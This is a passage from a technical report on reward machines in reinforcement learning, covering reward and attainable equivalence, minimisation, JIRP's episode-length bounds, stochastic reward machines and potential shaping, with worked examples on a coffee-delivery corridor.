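|---|---|---|---|
| A | g, n, n, n, … | 1 | 1 |
| B | n, g, g, g, … | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 |

An agent rewarded only for the first success should choose A. If every success is rewarded, the agent should choose B when the discount factor γ is above one half, because B's return is then γ/(1 − γ), which is more than 1. An agent with γ below one half should choose A under both rules.

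Which nodes of the same diagram can merge also depends on what we want to preserve. As a task automaton, it needs two nodes, because p0 and p2 accept the same continuations and merge. With first-time rewards, it also needs two, but p1 and p2 merge because neither gives any further reward. With every-time rewards, all three nodes merge into one.

This is a practical problem for anyone who minimises a task automaton first and adds rewards later. After p0 and p2 have merged, no assignment of rewards to the remaining arrows can reward only the first visit, because the node for "not at the goal" no longer records whether the agent has already visited the goal.

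### When success is permanent

The payment rule matters much less if success, once achieved, can't be undone. Suppose every continuation of an accepted sequence is also accepted, as in M₃, and let T be the step at which the agent first succeeds, counting from 0. If it never succeeds, T is infinite and γᵀ is 0. Three natural rules then give the following returns, with the two routes through the corridor as examples:

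| Rule | Return | Coffee first (T = 2) | Office first (T = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 on success | γᵀ | 0.81 | 0.6561 |
| Pay 1 per step from success on | γᵀ/(1 − γ) | 8.1 | 6.561 |
| Charge 1 per step until success | (γᵀ − 1)/(1 − γ) | −1.9 | −3.439 |

All three returns have the form αγᵀ + β, where α is positive and neither α nor β depends on what the agent does. The expected return is α times the expected γᵀ, plus β, so in any environment the best policy under each rule is the one with the highest expected γᵀ. The three rules therefore have the same optimal policies, even though their rewards differ at almost every step.

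The soft-optimal policy, however, is not the same under all three rules, because rewarding the agent at every step after success multiplies the returns by 10 at γ = 0.9 but leaves the entropy bonus unchanged. An agent rewarded only on success will therefore act more randomly. The result also depends on discounting. If the agent maximises its average reward per step over an infinite run, a single reward averages out to 0 and all policies are equally good, while rewarding every step after success still favours policies that succeed.

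Xu and colleagues single out a common kind of reward machine, which has marked final nodes and emits 1 on moving into a final node and 0 on every other arrow. If such a machine doesn't start in a final node and never leaves one, it accepts a sequence exactly when it has emitted 1 for some label in it. So two machines that meet these conditions have the same language if and only if they emit the same rewards. M is one such machine, with u2 as its final node. This may be why people so easily treat the coffee errand's automaton and its reward machine as the same object.

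### One reward machine, two verdicts

Equal rewards don't guarantee equal languages either. Trivially, changing which nodes accept can change the language without changing any rewards. But there are also pairs of machines with equal rewards where no choice of accepting nodes in the smaller machine reproduces the language of the larger one.

Toro Icarte and colleagues add decorations to the office, and breaking one ends the task without a reward. Let b be the label for a broken decoration, and let f be a failure node added to M. From u0 and u1, b leads to f with reward 0. Both f and u2 loop to themselves on every label, with reward 0.

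As nodes of a reward machine, f and u2 are equivalent because no more reward can be earned from either, so minimising merges them. As nodes of a task automaton they differ, because u2 accepts and f rejects. The machine reaches the merged node both after c, o (a delivery) and after b (a broken decoration). If that node accepts, the machine accepts a broken decoration as a success, and if it rejects, the machine never accepts a delivery.

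The merger makes no difference to an agent that only seeks reward, because none of its later actions matter in either case. But someone who checks the final node to see whether the errand succeeded can no longer tell from it, and would have to look back through the rewards for a 1. To preserve both rewards and verdicts, one can start the refinement with blocks of nodes that agree on both. The machine then keeps all four nodes.

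### Random rewards

So far each arrow has emitted a fixed reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) instead gives each arrow a probability distribution from which the reward is drawn. In its example, an agent digs up ore and sells it at a market where prices fluctuate, so the same haul might earn a reward of 0.95 one day and 1 the next. The labels still determine the next node, and only the rewards are random.

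Such machines can have the same optimal policies without having equal reward distributions. Corazza and colleagues call two machines *equivalent in expectation* if, on every label sequence, the rewards at each step have equal means, and they prove that such machines have the same optimal policy in any environment. The proof replaces every distribution with its mean. This leaves action values in the product unchanged, because they depend on rewards only through their means. The result is two ordinary reward machines that emit the same rewards on every sequence, so they have the same optimal policies.

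This weaker relation is also easier to learn. The same labels can produce a reward of 0.95 in one episode and 1 in another, and no ordinary reward machine can output both, so an algorithm that must match rewards exactly can't find a machine that fits. Corazza and colleagues instead look for the smallest machine whose mean rewards all lie within a known noise bound of the observed rewards, then use the data to correct the means.

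They have to assume that noise never completely hides a difference in means. For example, suppose one arrow gives rewards spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.15, and another gives rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. With a noise bound of 0.5, a single arrow with mean 0.5 would fit all of these rewards, so the learner could wrongly treat the two arrows as one. Confusing the range from 0 to 1 with the range from 0.1 to 0.9 would do no harm, because both have a mean of 0.5.

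Under this assumption, and given long enough episodes, the algorithm converges to a machine that is equivalent in expectation to the true one. In ten runs on each of two noisy tasks, mining and farming, it learned to act optimally. JIRP, which is designed for exact rewards, kept inferring larger machines on the mining task and timed out on both tasks. Without noise, the two algorithms did equally well.

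Equal mean rewards are enough here because the agent can work out the current node from the labels, so the rewards it receives give it no further information about the node. If the node is hidden, the reward may be evidence about which node the machine is in. The node can be hidden in the probabilistic reward machines of *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024), where a label determines only the probabilities of the next node.

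Suppose the agent spends two steps in a hall and must then walk to the left end or the right end. On the first step the machine moves, with equal probability, to a node where only the left end gives a reward of 1 or to a node where only the right end does. The agent sees the label n either way. In one version of the machine, the reward on the second step is 0. In another version, it is +1 or −1 with equal probability if the left end is the rewarded one, and +2 or −2 with equal probability if the right end is.

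The two versions have the same mean reward for every node and label. In the first version, the agent can only guess, and its expected return is half of 0.9², or 0.405. In the second, the size of the reward reveals which end is correct, so the agent always goes there and its expected return is 0.81. An agent that could see the node would get 0.81 in both versions.

When the agent can learn from its rewards in this way, matching the mean rewards is not enough. It is sufficient that the reward, next state and next node have the same joint distribution in both machines, for every state, node and action. Zhang and colleagues, whose environments also have a hidden component, can work with mean rewards because they assume that the agent cannot use rewards as observations during an episode.

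## Equal rewards on the sequences an environment permits

Reward equivalence compares two machines on every label sequence, including those that no agent could produce. A weaker condition can suffice when only one environment matters. A label sequence is *attainable* in an environment if some trajectory produces it. The trajectory must begin in a possible starting state, and at each step some action must lead to the next state with positive probability. Two reward machines are *attainably equivalent* in that environment if they emit the same reward at every step of every attainable label sequence.

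Suppose we rearrange the corridor so that the hall is at the left end, the coffee machine is in the middle and the office is at the right end. The agent still starts in the hall but must now pass the coffee machine to reach the office, so the first o in any attainable sequence comes after a c. M rewards the first o after a c and N rewards the first o, and here these are always the same o. The two machines are therefore attainably equivalent in this building, although M has three nodes and N has two. They are not reward-equivalent, because the one-label sequence o earns 0 from M and 1 from N. If someone opens a side door from the hall to the office, that sequence becomes attainable and the machines are no longer attainably equivalent.

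The definition does not depend on how likely a sequence is. A side door that opens once in a million tries is enough to make M and N inequivalent, even though their expected returns would hardly differ.

For an agent that stays in one environment, attainable equivalence is as good as reward equivalence. Two attainably equivalent machines give the same return on every trajectory that can happen, and trajectories that can't happen contribute nothing to an expected return. Every policy therefore has the same expected return under both machines, so the optimal and soft-optimal policies are the same.

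Circuit designers studied this relation long before there were reward machines. Kim and Newborn (1972), in *The Simplification of Sequential Machines with Input Restrictions*, simplified a machine by exploiting the fact that a second machine, which supplies its input, cannot generate certain sequences. Larrauri and Bloem (2021), in *Minimization and Synthesis of the Tail in Sequential Compositions of Mealy machines*, call the machine that supplies the input the head and the machine that receives it the tail, and note that one tail can replace another exactly when the two agree on every sequence the head can output. If the head is an environment and the tail is a reward machine, this condition is attainable equivalence.

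### Searching the reachable triples

To test two machines for reward equivalence, we ran them side by side and listed the pairs of nodes they reached. To test for attainable equivalence, we run the environment alongside them and list triples (s, u, v) of a state, a node of the first machine and a node of the second. The list starts with each possible starting state, paired with the two initial nodes. For each triple, and each state s′ that some action can lead to from s, we compare the rewards the two machines give on the label L(s′). If the rewards differ, the machines are not attainably equivalent, and the route to that step is a counterexample. Otherwise we add the triple of s′ and the nodes the two machines move to, unless it is already on the list.

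In the rearranged corridor, the search for M and N runs as follows:

| Triple (cell, M, N) | Step left | Step right |
|---|---|---|
| (hall, u0, v0) | n, both pay 0, same triple | c, both pay 0, to (coffee, u1, v0) |
| (coffee, u1, v0) | n, both pay 0, to (hall, u1, v0) | o, both pay 1, to (office, u2, v1) |
| (hall, u1, v0) | n, both pay 0, same triple | c, both pay 0, to (coffee, u1, v0) |
| (office, u2, v1) | c, both pay 0, to (coffee, u2, v1) | o, both pay 0, same triple |
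| (coffee, u2, v1) | n, both pay 0, to (hall, u2, v1) | o, both pay 0, to (office, u2, v1) |
| (hall, u2, v1) | n, both pay 0, same triple | c, both pay 0, to (coffee, u2, v1) |

The search reaches six of the eighteen possible triples and finds no difference. Without the environment, it would have stopped at the first pair, (u0, v0), because the two nodes give different rewards on o. But o cannot come next from the hall, so the search continues. The side door adds a step labelled o from (hall, u0, v0), which makes the search stop there.

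If the machines have node sets U and U′, there are at most |S|·|U|·|U′| triples. As with pairs of nodes, a shortest route to a difference never visits the same triple twice. It therefore reaches the last triple before the difference in at most |S|·|U|·|U′| − 1 steps, and the difference appears on the next step. So if the two machines differ on any attainable sequence, they differ on one with at most |S|·|U|·|U′| labels.

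Partition refinement lowers this limit, as it did for automata. Moore's algorithm can run on one diagram that contains all |S|·(|U| + |U′|) pairs (s, u) and (s, v), with the next state as the input. It starts with one block for each state s, so that pairs in the same block have the same possible next states and can be compared. Each round that makes a split adds at least one block, so at most |S|·(|U| + |U′| − 1) rounds can do so, and a shortest difference has at most that many labels. For M and N in the rearranged corridor, the limit falls from 18 to 12. With one state, the formula becomes the earlier limit of m + n − 1 for reward machines.

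### How long JIRP's episodes must be

The same question about length comes up when an agent has to learn the machine. JIRP, the algorithm of Xu and colleagues, revises its hypothesis about the reward machine whenever an episode brings rewards that the hypothesis did not predict. Suppose the true machine has node set U. Xu and colleagues prove that if each episode can last at least

2^(|S|+1) · (|U| + 1) − 1

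steps, then with probability 1 JIRP eventually arrives at a machine that is attainably equivalent to the true one, and its policy converges to an optimal one.

Their proof relies on JIRP always giving every action a positive probability, so that over infinitely many episodes it almost surely produces every attainable sequence that fits into an episode. Each new hypothesis is a smallest machine that agrees with all the episodes that contradicted earlier hypotheses. The true machine also agrees with those episodes, so no hypothesis has more than |U| nodes. There are only finitely many machines of that size, so the revisions must stop. If the last hypothesis still differed from the true machine on some attainable sequence, it would differ on one short enough to fit into an episode. JIRP would eventually produce that sequence and revise the hypothesis again.

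The required episode length comes from a bound on the shortest attainable sequence on which the two machines' rewards differ. To get this bound, Xu and colleagues convert the environment into a deterministic automaton that reads labels. The same label may lead to several states, so the automaton must track the set of states the environment might be in, and there can be 2^|S| such sets. The search over triples avoids the exponential because it follows one trajectory at a time, and one trajectory is enough to show that a sequence is attainable.

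The theorem therefore holds for much shorter episodes. Hypotheses have at most |U| nodes, so |S|·|U|² steps are enough to expose any difference. That many steps also let the agent reach every reachable state–node pair, which the proof needs for learning the policy. Xu and colleagues' office experiment used a 9-by-12 grid and episodes of 1,000 steps. If the true machine has four nodes, their formula requires episodes of about 3 × 10³³ steps, while |S|·|U|² is 1,728 and the limit from partition refinement is 756.

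Someone who has both machines and a map of the environment can use the bound on triples to find how long a counterexample could be. JIRP's bound is a condition on training, for an agent that has neither. Neither bound limits the number of episodes, and an attainable sequence may be so unlikely that no practical amount of training would produce it.

### The car that learned a different machine

In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, the learner learns a machine that is only attainably equivalent to the true one. A car must drive from A to B through a residential area where the horizontal roads have priority. At an intersection, it must stop for exactly one time unit if it is on an ordinary road and must not stop if it is on a priority road. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching B without breaking these rules and 0 otherwise. The labels record whether the car stopped at an intersection,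 whether it ended the step on a priority road, and whether it is at B.

In a typical run, the last machine that JIRP inferred differed from the true machine, but the two agreed on every attainable label sequence. Such machines can differ only on sequences that the environment can't produce. For example, a car that stands still on an ordinary road can't end that step on a priority road, so what a machine does with that combination of labels doesn't matter.

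JIRP's policy became optimal within 100,000 training steps, while the reward from two other methods stayed near zero for up to two million. One was Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and it was given one extra bit per label to record whether that label had ever occurred. The other was a hierarchical method that chose among subtasks. The comparison is slightly unfair to Q-learning, because the bit for stopping stays on once the car has stopped anywhere, so it doesn't show whether the car has already stopped at its current intersection. A machine with a node for "stopped on an ordinary road" can keep track of this.

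On four errands in the office grid, JIRP's policy became optimal within 150,000 steps, while the other methods reached 60% of the best average reward in 200,000. On four crafting tasks based on Minecraft, JIRP's policy became optimal in 400,000 steps, while the others reached 50% of the best average reward in 600,000. The convergence theorem doesn't cover these runs because it requires a smallest consistent machine at each revision. Xu and colleagues used a faster method that merges nodes as long as the result fits the data, which doesn't guarantee the smallest machine.

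### Two smallest machines for one building

The smallest reward machine for a task is unique up to the names of its nodes when every label sequence can occur, but it may not be unique when some sequences cannot.

Suppose the office door in the rearranged corridor locks behind the agent, so that an agent in the office stays there and reads o forever. In this building, M is attainably equivalent to N and also to the following machine K, which gives a reward for every o that comes directly after a c:

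| Node of K | On c | On o | On n |
|---|---|---|---|
| k0 (last label was not c) | to k1, pays 0 | stays, pays 0 | stays, pays 0 |
| k1 (last label was c) | stays, pays 0 | to k0, pays 1 | to k0, pays 0 |

The agent can enter the office only from the coffee machine, so the first o always comes directly after a c. All later o's come after another o. So N and K both give 1 on the first o and 0 on everything else. A machine with one node can't do this, because it gives the same reward on every o. N and K are therefore both smallest machines for this building, but they aren't isomorphic, because N gives 1 on o at its initial node and K gives 0.

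K and N also stop agreeing with M in different environments. If the agent can leave the office, K rewards it for every further round trip to the coffee machine, while N still agrees with M. If the door locks but the agent may also start inside the office, N gives 1 on the first o there, while K agrees with M and gives 0.

We can see what has happened to the Myhill–Nerode argument by calling two attainable histories *compatible* if they earn the same rewards on every continuation possible after both. Three attainable histories in the locked building are ε (in the hall without coffee), c (at the coffee machine) and "c, o" (in the office).

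- ε and c are compatible. The only continuations possible after both begin with a step into the hall, and from there the next o is the first one in either case.
- ε and "c, o" are compatible because they have no possible continuation in common. After ε the next label is n or c, and after "c, o" it is o.
- c and "c, o" are not compatible, because the continuation o earns 1 after c and 0 after "c, o".

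Compatibility is therefore not transitive. It would be if all sequences were allowed, because if z earns the same after x as after y, and the same after y as after w, then it earns the same after x as after w. Here that argument fails because the middle history is ε, and o cannot follow ε. Without transitivity, compatibility doesn't divide the histories into classes, and we have to choose what to merge. N merges M's nodes u0 and u1, while K merges u0 and u2. We can't do both, because u1 and u2 must stay separate.

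A machine is called *incompletely specified* if its table has blanks, where a next node or an output is missing. The same difficulty arises for these machines. *The current approaches to state minimization* (Perkowski, 1997) states that compatibility is an equivalence relation for complete machines, but that for incomplete ones the smallest machine is not unique up to isomorphism. A reward machine's blanks come from the environment. In the locked building, M's node u0 can have a blank under o, and u2 can have blanks under c and n.

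*A Fast State Reduction Algorithm for Incompletely Specified Finite State Machines* (Higuchi and Matsunaga, 1996) describes the groups of nodes that must replace the classes. The nodes in each group must be compatible in pairs, and every node must be in at least one group. The groups may overlap, but they must be *closed*, meaning that for each label, the nodes that follow from one group must all lie together in some group, because the merged node can have only one arrow per label. Each group then becomes one node of the new machine. In the paper's example, which has six nodes, A to F, A is compatible with B and B with E, but A and E have conflicting outputs. The groups {A, B, C}, {D, E} and {F} satisfy all the conditions and reduce the six nodes to three.

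Finding the smallest such machine is NP-complete, according to the page for Saarland University's *MeMin*, a program that solves the problem exactly.

Blanks in M's own table cannot always describe an environment. Which labels can come next depends on the current state, and if several states share a label, the labels so far may not determine the state. Kim and Newborn's method therefore tracks sets of possible states, as Xu and colleagues' proof does, and the intermediate machine can grow to size 2^|H|·|T| for a head H and a tail T. Larrauri and Bloem let one label lead to several nodes at once and require the replacement to be correct along all the branches. Their intermediate machine has size proportional to |H|·|T|. Minimising it still takes exponential time in the worst case, but the older method takes doubly exponential time.

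### Separating automata

A similar problem arises for task automata. An automaton *separates* two disjoint languages L₁ and L₂ if it accepts every sequence in L₁ and rejects every sequence in L₂. It may accept or reject any other sequence. If L₁ contains the attainable sequences that count as success and L₂ contains the attainable sequences that do not, then a smallest separating automaton is a smallest automaton that classifies every attainable sequence correctly.

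An automaton that separates L₁ from L₂ can be much smaller than the automaton for L₁. In an example from *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026), L₁ contains the sequences with an even number of a's and an even number of b's, and its automaton needs four nodes. If L₂ contains the sequences of odd length, two nodes are enough to separate the languages, because the automaton only has to check whether the length is even. This smaller automaton also accepts the sequence a, b, but that doesn't matter because the sequence belongs to neither language.

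Their algorithm learns a smallest separating automaton from two kinds of query. The first submits a single sequence and gets the answer "accept", "reject" or "don't care". The second submits a proposed automaton and gets a counterexample if the automaton doesn't separate the languages. The algorithm stores the answers in a tree and looks for sequences that must lead to different nodes of the automaton, because some continuation gets "accept" after one and "reject" after the other. A constraint solver then searches for an automaton with n nodes that fits the whole tree. The algorithm increases n only when no such automaton exists, or when it has found more than n sequences that all need different nodes, so the automaton it returns is a smallest one.

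In the example, two automata with two nodes each still fit the answers to the questions about ε, a, b, "a, a" and "a, b". If the solver proposes the wrong one, the counterexample "b, b" rules it out.

With a limit of 200 seconds per problem, the algorithm solved 1,805 of 1,900 standard test problems, while an earlier algorithm for the same kind of questions solved 1,073. Laumen and colleagues also tried it on an online store that crashes when a customer adds an item to the cart twice and then removes it. An automaton that accepts exactly the inputs leading to the crash needs 20 nodes, because it also has to track things like logging in and out. When the algorithm could ignore inputs that the store doesn't allow, it found a compact automaton that describes only the bug. The algorithm doesn't handle Mealy machines yet, so it can't learn reward machines directly. It is also unknown whether any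 algorithm can succeed with a polynomial number of these questions.

### Minimal and blind-minimal products

An agent plans on the product of environment and machine, so one might minimise the product instead of the machine. This restores uniqueness because pairs (s, u) and (s, v) with the same environment state have the same possible continuations, which makes "earns the same on every possible continuation" a transitive relation among such pairs.

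In the locked building, the agent can reach four pairs in the product with M: (hall, u0), (hall, u1), (coffee, u1) and (office, u2). The two hall pairs give the same rewards on every possible continuation, and merging them leaves one pair for each cell. The products with N and K each have three reachable pairs and are identical up to renaming. The agent needs no memory beyond its position in this building, although any machine that reads only labels needs two nodes.

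Thiébaux and colleagues studied both ways of comparing pairs for planning problems. They call an expanded state space *minimal* if the agent can reach all of its expanded states and no two that share an underlying state earn the same rewards on every feasible continuation. It is *blind minimal* if this holds when we compare rewards on all continuations, feasible or not. In the locked building, the blind-minimal product keeps both hall pairs, because o would earn 0 at (hall, u0) and 1 at (hall, u1), although o can't come next at either.

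The difference can be larger. Suppose an agent earns a reward whenever q holds and p held exactly k steps earlier. A machine for this rule has to remember whether p held at each of the last k steps, which can take 2ᵏ nodes. If the environment never allows q to hold k steps after p, no reward is possible, so the minimal state space omits all of the memory that the blind-minimal one keeps.

Thiébaux and colleagues nevertheless chose blind minimality because they wanted to use planners that build the expanded state space gradually, follow the most promising routes, and can return a usable plan when time runs out. To recognise that a distinction will never matter, such a planner may have to look far ahead, through states it would otherwise never build. An earlier method did produce minimal state spaces, but it first had to go through all the environment's states repeatedly, and in the worst case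 the number of passes was exponential in the length of the reward formulas. In their experiments, working with the larger, blind-minimal state space often took less total computing time than finding the minimal one.

De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, also minimise the reward machine by itself before combining it with the environment. Their machine has to give the correct rewards on every input sequence, so it remains correct if a change to the environment, such as opening a side door, later permits new sequences.

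## Different rewards, same optimal policies in every environment

Machines with different rewards can have the same optimal policies, as doubling M's rewards showed. A designer can also add a reward for picking up the coffee, as long as they reduce later rewards by the right amounts. Both kinds of change preserve the optimal policies in every environment, and essentially no other kinds do.

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same number c > 0. Every policy's expected return is then c times what it was, so the best policies stay the best. *Potential shaping* gives each node u a number Φ(u), its potential. If the label a takes the machine from u to u′, the new reward is

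δᵣ′(u, a) = δᵣ(u, a) + γΦ(u′) − Φ(u).

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced shaping for ordinary reward functions, with a potential for each state of the environment. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead assigned potentials to the nodes of a reward machine.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

Write Φₜ for the potential of the machine's node just before step t. Over a whole run, shaping adds the following to the return:

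(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + …

The γΦ₁ in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ₁ from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. After t steps only γᵗΦₜ − Φ₀ is left. The machine has finitely many nodes, so its potentials are bounded and γᵗΦₜ shrinks to 0. The total effect is therefore −Φ₀, whatever labels the machine reads.

Every run starts at the same node, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy, including those that use the whole history, by the same amount. The optimal policies and the soft-optimal policy therefore stay the same in every environment. Multiplying the rewards by c, however, can change the soft-optimal policy, with the same effect as dividing λ by c. Near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal after shaping, as Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper by Ng and co-authors.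 For example, a policy that was 0.1 short of the best return is still 0.1 short after shaping.

To shape the coffee machine M, let Φ(u1) = 0.5 and let the other two potentials be 0. With γ = 0.9, the rewards become:

| Node | On c | On o | On n |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 (no coffee) | to u1, pays 0.45 | stays, pays 0 | stays, pays 0 |
| u1 (coffee held) | stays, pays −0.05 | to u2, pays 0.5 | stays, pays −0.05 |
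| u2 (done) | stays, pays 0 | stays, pays 0 | stays, pays 0 |

The agent now receives 0.45 for the coffee, loses 0.05 for each step it spends holding it, and receives only 0.5 on delivery. The sequence c, n, o returns

0.45 − 0.9 · 0.05 + 0.81 · 0.5 = 0.45 − 0.045 + 0.405 = 0.81,

the same as before. An agent that picks up the coffee and never delivers it gets 0.45 and then loses 0.05 at every later step. Those losses have a discounted total of 0.45, so its return is 0, which is also what M gives.

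The small losses are necessary to preserve the optimal policy. Suppose a designer adds 0.45 for the pickup and changes nothing else, and the building has two coffee machines. The agent can reach one of them in a single step, but the door then locks behind it and it can never get to the office. The other is far away, so the agent gets its coffee at step 11 and reaches the office at step 12. With only the bonus added, the near machine is worth 0.45 and the far one 0.42, so the agent chooses the near one. Under the shaped rewards, the near machine is worth 0 and the far one 0.28, exactly as under M.

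Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), quoted in Klassen's slides, made this mistake when training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

### Matching discounts and the ends of episodes

The cancellation works only if the γ in the shaping formula is the agent's own discount factor. If the designer uses γ′ and the agent discounts by γ, each step that ends at node u adds an uncancelled (γ′ − γ)Φ(u) to the reward. An agent with γ = 0.99 that receives the rewards in the table above effectively loses 0.045 for every step that ends with it holding coffee. If it needs twenty steps through the hall between the coffee machine and the office, the errand returns about −0.05, so the agent does better not to pick up the coffee. Under M the same errand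 would return 0.81. So two machines can have the same optimal policies in every environment at one discount factor but not at another.

The cancellation also assumes that the run never ends. If it stops after t steps, the term γᵗΦₜ remains, and it can differ between policies. For example, adding the same number b to every reward doesn't change the optimal policies in a run that never ends, because it amounts to shaping with the constant potential −b/(1 − γ). Let b = 0.2 in the corridor with M, so that every potential is −2. Fetching the coffee and delivering it at step 2 then returns 2.81, while never delivering returns 2. But if the episode ends on delivery, the agent that delivers at step 2 collects the extra 0.2 only three times and its return falls to 1.35. Never delivering still returns 2, so it is now optimal never to deliver the coffee.

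Setting the potential after the last step to 0 fixes this. The final reward in the example becomes 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, and delivery returns 2.81 again. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) include this requirement in their definition of shaping in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Without discounting (γ = 1), every policy must also eventually reach a final state that it never leaves and where it earns nothing more, and the potential of that state must be 0 (Klassen).

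The requirement can produce odd-looking rewards. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' errand with decorations, a delivery and a breakage both end the episode. Their method gives the two working nodes potentials of −0.9 and −1, and both endings have potential 0. An agent without coffee therefore receives 0.9 for breaking a decoration, and an agent with coffee receives 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues call it unfortunate that they can't give good and bad endings different potentials. The reward for breakage doesn't change which policies are optimal, because all returns from the start rise by 0.9. An agent that wanders for ever without coffee receives 0.09 per step, which also adds up to 0.9 after discounting, and a delivery gives a reward of 2. In a machine that loops for ever at a failure node, that node can have any potential, because the rewards on the loop offset the change in the reward for entering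 it.

### Shaping can add nodes

Let Z be the machine with one node that pays 0 on every label. Under Z every policy is optimal in every environment. The following machine Y has two nodes:

| Node of Y | On c | On o or n |
|---|---|---|
| y0 (last label was not c) | to y1, pays 0.9 | stays, pays 0 |
| y1 (last label was c) | stays, pays −0.1 | to y0, pays −1 |

These rewards come from shaping zero rewards with the potential Φ(y0) = 0 and Φ(y1) = 1. Every infinite label sequence therefore has return 0, so every policy is optimal in every environment under Y, too. But y0 and y1 give different rewards on c, so they are not reward-equivalent, Moore's algorithm can't merge them, and Y is the smallest machine that emits its rewards.

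The same construction works for any number of nodes n. If every node is reachable from the initial node and every arrow has zero reward, we can shape the machine with a potential Φ that takes a different value at each node. The return from each node u is then −Φ(u) on every sequence. Since these returns differ, no two nodes emit the same rewards, and the machine is minimal. A task in which the agent's actions make no difference to the return can therefore have a minimal reward machine of any size.

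The number of Myhill–Nerode classes measures how much memory it takes to reproduce a particular stream of rewards. Two reward machines can have different numbers of classes even if they define the same task, in the sense of having the same optimal policies in every environment.

### Later returns that differ by a constant

Shaping changes how the reward is spread over time, so a relation unaffected by shaping has to compare discounted totals. The relation and the normal form below are this report's own derivation. They assume a fixed discount factor with 0 < γ < 1, finitely many nodes, and runs that never end.

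Let G(u, w) be the return from starting at node u and reading the infinite label sequence w. Two nodes u and v are *shift-equivalent* if there is a constant k such that

G(u, w) − G(v, w) = k for every w.

Whatever happens next, the agent earns k more from u than from v. Its choices can't affect k, so it has no reason to behave differently at the two nodes. Two histories are shift-equivalent if they lead to shift-equivalent nodes.

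The clearest case is a node that always gives reward 1 and a node that always gives reward 0. At the initial node, o leads to the first, c leads to the second, and n stays put, all with reward 0. These three nodes all emit different rewards. But the return from the first node is always 1/(1 − γ) = 10 and the return from the second is always 0, so the two are shift-equivalent with k = 10. We can merge them into one node that always gives reward 0 if we add the difference, discounted by one step, to the reward for entering the first node. This adds γ/(1 − γ) = 9 to the reward for o at the initial node. The resulting machine has two nodes and gives the same return as the original on every sequence.

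To do this systematically, choose one label as a reference, say n, and let Φ(u) be the return from u if every later label is n. These numbers satisfy

Φ(u) = δᵣ(u, n) + γΦ(δᵤ(u, n)),

and since the n arrows from any node eventually enter a cycle, they are easy to compute. Now shape the machine with Φ. Every node then pays 0 on n. Finally, minimise the result as an ordinary reward machine.

The minimisation merges exactly the shift-equivalent nodes. Let G′ be the return after shaping, so that G′(u, w) = G(u, w) − Φ(u). If u and v emit the same rewards after shaping, their G′ are equal, so their original returns differ by the constant Φ(u) − Φ(v). Conversely, suppose the original returns differ by k. Taking w = n, n, n, … shows that k = Φ(u) − Φ(v), so G′(u, w) = G′(v, w) for every w. We still have to show that the individual rewards agree. For any label a, let u′ and v′ be the next nodes and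 r(u) and r(v) the shaped rewards. Then

r(u) + γG′(u′, w) = r(v) + γG′(v′, w) for every w.

With w = n, n, n, … both G′ terms are 0, so r(u) = r(v). Therefore G′(u′, w) = G′(v′, w) for every w, and the same argument applies to the next pair of nodes.

The normal form has one node for each class of shift-equivalent histories, and no machine with the same returns up to a constant has fewer nodes. If two histories lead such a machine to the same node, its later returns are identical after both. After each history, these returns differ from the original machine's later returns by a constant. The original machine's later returns after the two histories therefore also differ by a constant, so the histories are shift-equivalent. A different reference label changes the rewards in the normal form but not the number of nodes.

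M pays 0 on n at every node, so it is already in normal form, and it really does need three nodes. The shaped version of M turns back into M, and Y shrinks to Z. The procedure also accounts for the three payment rules that had the same optimal policies when success was permanent. On the nodes of M they give:

| Rule | Φ(u0), Φ(u1), Φ(u2) | Reward for delivery, before | Reward for delivery, after |
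|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 on success | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pay 1 per step from success on | 0, 0, 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Charge 1 per step until success | −10, −10, 0 | 0 | 10 |

After shaping, all other rewards are 0 under every rule. Dividing by the largest absolute reward removes the remaining factor of 10, and all three machines become M.

The last step tests rewards for exact equality. Potentials computed with rounded decimals can make two equal rewards differ in the last digit and prevent a merge, so a program should use fractions or a small tolerance.

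### The same idea in weighted automata

People who work on speech and language processing have long used a similar procedure called *weight pushing*. A weighted automaton has a number, called a weight, on each arrow, and assigns each accepted sequence the total of the weights along its route. Different distributions of weight along a route can give the same total, so the ordinary minimisation algorithm may miss nodes that could merge. Suppose one node's outgoing arrows have weights 0 and 1, and another's have weights 4 and 5 but the same labels and destinations. Subtracting 4 from each of the second node's outgoing arrows and adding 4 to each of its incoming ones makes the two nodes duplicates.

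In general, pushing adds d(next) − d(current) to each arrow's weight, where d(q) is the lowest total weight of any path from node q to the end. This is potential shaping without a discount. It puts the automaton in a canonical form, so an unweighted algorithm can minimise it by treating each weight as part of the label. *Pushing for weighted tree automata* (2017) extends the method to automata that read trees. For a deterministic automaton M with node set Q, this reduces minimisation time from order |M| · |Q| to order |M| log |Q|, the same as without weights.

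Reward machines differ from weighted automata in that they have a discount and can discard the weight left over at the start, which a weighted automaton has to keep as an initial weight. The choice of reference is arbitrary. Pushing uses the lowest-weight continuation, and the counterpart for rewards is the highest return any label sequence could earn from a node. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute these numbers, but they use the negatives for shaping, to encourage the agent to make progress. This doubles the constant difference between two shift-equivalent nodes instead of removing it, so it doesn't yield a normal form.

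Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, choose a representative differently. They treat shaping as the gradient of a potential and pick the reward function whose *divergence* is zero. If all transitions have equal weight, zero divergence means that the rewards on transitions out of each state add up to γ times the sum of the rewards on transitions into it. Every class of reward functions related by shaping contains exactly one such function, and it has the smallest sum of squared rewards in the class.

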